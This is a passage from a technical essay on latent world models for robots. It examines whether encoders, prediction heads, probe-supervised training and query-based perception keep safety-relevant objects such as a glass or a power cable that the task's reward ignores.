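Below a weight of 0.25, the best encoder leaves out the glass, just as it would without the head. In a system with fixed targets, such as TD-MPC2, training pushes less strongly toward dropping the glass, so the threshold should be lower. However, raising λ may make a network with limited capacity represent the block less well.

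The head has even less effect on the encoder when harm is rare. If half of the images show a broken glass, a head with no information about the glass has a cross-entropy of 0.69 nats, and the encoder can remove all of it by representing the glass. If one image in 1,000 shows a broken glass, the encoder can remove only 0.008 nats. The designer can compensate by including broken glasses more often in training or giving those images more weight.

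A head can also predict well without changing the latent state much. If the encoder leaves a faint trace of the glass, the head can multiply it by a large number, while the trace stays too faint to affect the dynamics model or the distances between latent states. This may be one reason joint training with a safety predictor left most of the maze's scene pairs unseparated. For a plain and common feature, few labels can be enough. For example, reward labels on 2 percent of transitions restored the bit in Pendharkar's images.

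SPOWL's cost predictors are heads of this kind. SafeDreamer adds one to a Dreamer-family model, where reconstruction already encourages the encoder to represent visible hazards.

### Training with the probe

Zahorodnii (2025), in *Improving World Models Using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes*, turned the probe itself into a training signal. The setting was the game Flappy Bird, in which a bird flaps its way between pipes. The model received 180 distance readings, which an encoder compressed to eight numbers. A recurrent network learned to predict the next eight numbers and the end of the episode, while linear probes read facts about the game from its hidden state r:

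$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}+\lambda\sum_{k,t}(W_k r_t-f_{k,t})^2$$

Here f is the true value of fact k at time t, and W holds the probe's weights. The facts in the loss were the bird's height, vertical speed and angle.

Prediction error on both training and test data kept falling as the probe weight λ rose to 64, across 20 random starts per setting. At that weight, a network did about as well as one twice its size without the probes. Training was also more stable with the probes. Of the networks with 256 hidden units, 62.5 percent finished training without diverging, compared with 10 percent without the probes. For networks with 128 units, the figures were 30 and 7.5 percent.

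Zahorodnii also found that facts missing from the loss were easier to read from the trained network than from an untrained one at λ = 64, but not at λ = 0. This is the most hopeful result for anyone who can't list every consequence, but it is weak evidence that a model would keep the glass. The unlisted facts came from the same small game, where the pipes affect the distance readings that the network already had to predict. A decoder-free model can also lose the glass first in the encoder, which this experiment didn't test. Zahorodnii trained the encoder by reconstruction and froze it before adding the probes, so they could change what the recurrent network carried forward but not what the encoder took from the sensor.

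### Redrawing features instead of pixels

A broad target spares the designer from listing facts. Pixels are one such target, but small objects count for little in a pixel loss. Fu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Parsimonious Latents*, use the output of a frozen, pretrained image network called DINOv2 instead. Their model, TC-WM, maps these features linearly to a compact latent state and trains without reward on

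$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L^{z}_{\text{dyn}}+\mathcal L^{s}_{\text{dyn}}+\lambda_{\text{align}}\mathcal L_{\text{align}}+\lambda_{\text{rec}}\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}$$

The first term penalises errors in the predicted next latent state, and the second penalises errors in predicted proprioception, the robot's readings of its own joints and gripper. The alignment term ties part of the latent state to those readings. The last term penalises errors in a linear decoder's reconstruction of the image features from the latent state.

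Only the last term directly encourages the model to keep the glass, because a glass that never touches the arm has no effect on the arm's readings. If the picture is divided into 256 patches, the glass covers four and the television about 205. If leaving out the glass changes each of its patches' features by 1 unit, and drawing the video slightly wrong changes each of its patches' features by 0.1, the squared error is 4 × 1² = 4 for the missing glass and about 205 × 0.1² = 2 for the video. In the earlier pixel example, the video's error was about 50 times larger than the missing glass's. This advantage over pixels disappears if DINOv2 gives a transparent glass nearly the same features as the bare table.

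Rare changes can still be lost. With a linear encoder and a linear decoder, the reconstruction loss alone is smallest when the latent state contains the directions in which the features vary most, and a glass that breaks in one recording in a thousand adds little variation. The masked world model that left the other blocks out of its predictions was also reconstructing frozen features.

Fu and colleagues removed the losses one at a time on Lift, a task where an arm picks up a block. Without the reconstruction term, the latent state collapsed, and planning success and image quality fell sharply. Without the terms for the robot's readings, image quality stayed mostly intact but planning success fell. Linear probes recovered the true state, including the positions of the objects the arm handled, better from TC-WM than from the other models. On visually complex tasks such as Push-T, though, several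 other models produced more accurate future images, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the compact state can lose low-level detail. They didn't probe for an object that the task ignores.

### Choosing the object with a query

*World Models with Configurable Perception* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced ConfigWM, which lets a user name the object that the latent state should contain. Each training example for its encoder consists of a cluttered image, a query such as "red T block" and a clean image without the other blocks. The encoder learns to predict DINOv2's features for the clean image from the cluttered image and the query. Shen and colleagues then freeze the encoder and train a dynamics model like LeWorldModel's on its output.

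They tested it on three tasks, with as many as eight moving distractors that looked like the target. Each model planned with the same number of distractors it was trained with. The table gives the percentage of goals reached with no distractors and with eight.

| Task | LeWorldModel | Same dynamics on plain DINOv2 features | ConfigWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 100.0, then 40.7 | 98.0, then 52.7 | 97.3, then 94.0 |
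| Push-T | 81.3, then 6.0 | 58.7, then 4.0 | 49.3, then 36.0 |
| OGBench-Cube | 80.7, then 52.7 | 81.3, then 53.3 | 83.3, then 68.0 |

ConfigWM's performance dropped little as the scenes became more cluttered. Scores on linear probes for the task's physical quantities fell by only 0.005 on average, compared with 0.497 for the competing models. However, ConfigWM did much worse than LeWorldModel on the clean version of Push-T.

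The query controls what the latent state contains. Changing only the colour in the query made a decoder draw a different block from the same image. Naming the wrong object cut average success on the cluttered tasks from 67.8 to 31.6 percent, close to the 29.1 percent of a policy that acted at random.

A query for the glass would probably preserve it, but a query for the block would train the encoder to remove the glass. In a further experiment on real images, Shen and colleagues had an image editor insert plausible objects that were irrelevant to the task, and trained encoders to ignore them. A measure of how well linear probes could locate the inserted objects fell by 17.9 percentage points, while the same measure for the task-relevant region hardly changed. Such an editor might insert an object like a drinking glass on a kitchen table.

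### The power cable

The table might also have a power cable running to a lamp, which the arm can pull out of its socket. The reward doesn't depend on the cable, and the designer, who added a prediction head for the glass, overlooked it. The glass head is trained only on the label for the glass, so its loss doesn't push the encoder to represent the cable unless the two share visual features. A probe for the glass would succeed, but the latent state would contain the same amount of information about the cable as before, or less if the glass took up some of the capacity.

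The entries below follow from the losses, since no experiment has compared these remedies on the same scene.

| Remedy | Glass | Power cable |
|---|---|---|
| Add a reward for shelving the glass, in the same scenes | Required, if the encoder doesn't know the task | Not required |
| Add a head for the glass | Required, if the weight is high enough | Not required |
| Redraw pretrained features | Encouraged | Encouraged, though a thin cable covers little of the image |
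| Query the glass | Kept | Suppressed |
| Query the block | Suppressed | Suppressed |

A broader label helps somewhat. For example, a head could predict whether anything other than the block has moved, which would cover the cable without naming it. But whoever defines the label still decides what counts as movement, and might not count a plug slipping a centimetre out of its socket. Another option is to predict a target that wasn't designed around particular objects, such as the random function of the image that preserved extra details in the counting test.

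### Robustness against foresight

Any remedy that keeps the cable will probably also keep some shadows and wood grain. Fu and colleagues argue that a robot crossing a room needs the layout and the movable objects, not the colour of the walls or the texture of the sofa, and that irrelevant detail uses up the model's capacity. Zhu points out that a world model doesn't have to capture everything in its environment. The clutter experiments support this view. Training on cluttered scenes didn't fix the models without a query, and LeWorldModel's success on Push-T fell to 4 percent with a single extra block.

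The strongest reason to keep more information is that the model discards it before anyone knows what will matter. The distractor benchmarks can't measure the harm this causes. Shen and colleagues pasted their extra objects into the images and left the simulator unchanged. The robot could never hit one, so a model that would also ignore a real glass would earn the same score.

The planner also causes some of the conflict, because ConfigWM and its competitors score plans by the distance to an encoded goal image. A designer could keep a rich latent state and score only part of it, as Singh did in TwoRoom, but the dynamics model would still have to predict irrelevant motion.

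With numerical inputs, keeping everything seems to do little harm to performance. Obando-Ceron and colleagues' agent without an encoder, which used the raw readings directly, matched or beat Newt in all four groups of tasks. Keeping everything is harder with cameras, because they record the television along with the glass. A separate safety encoder, like the one in the maze, adds nothing to the planner's latent state, but it learns from labels, so it would miss the cable for the same reason as the head.
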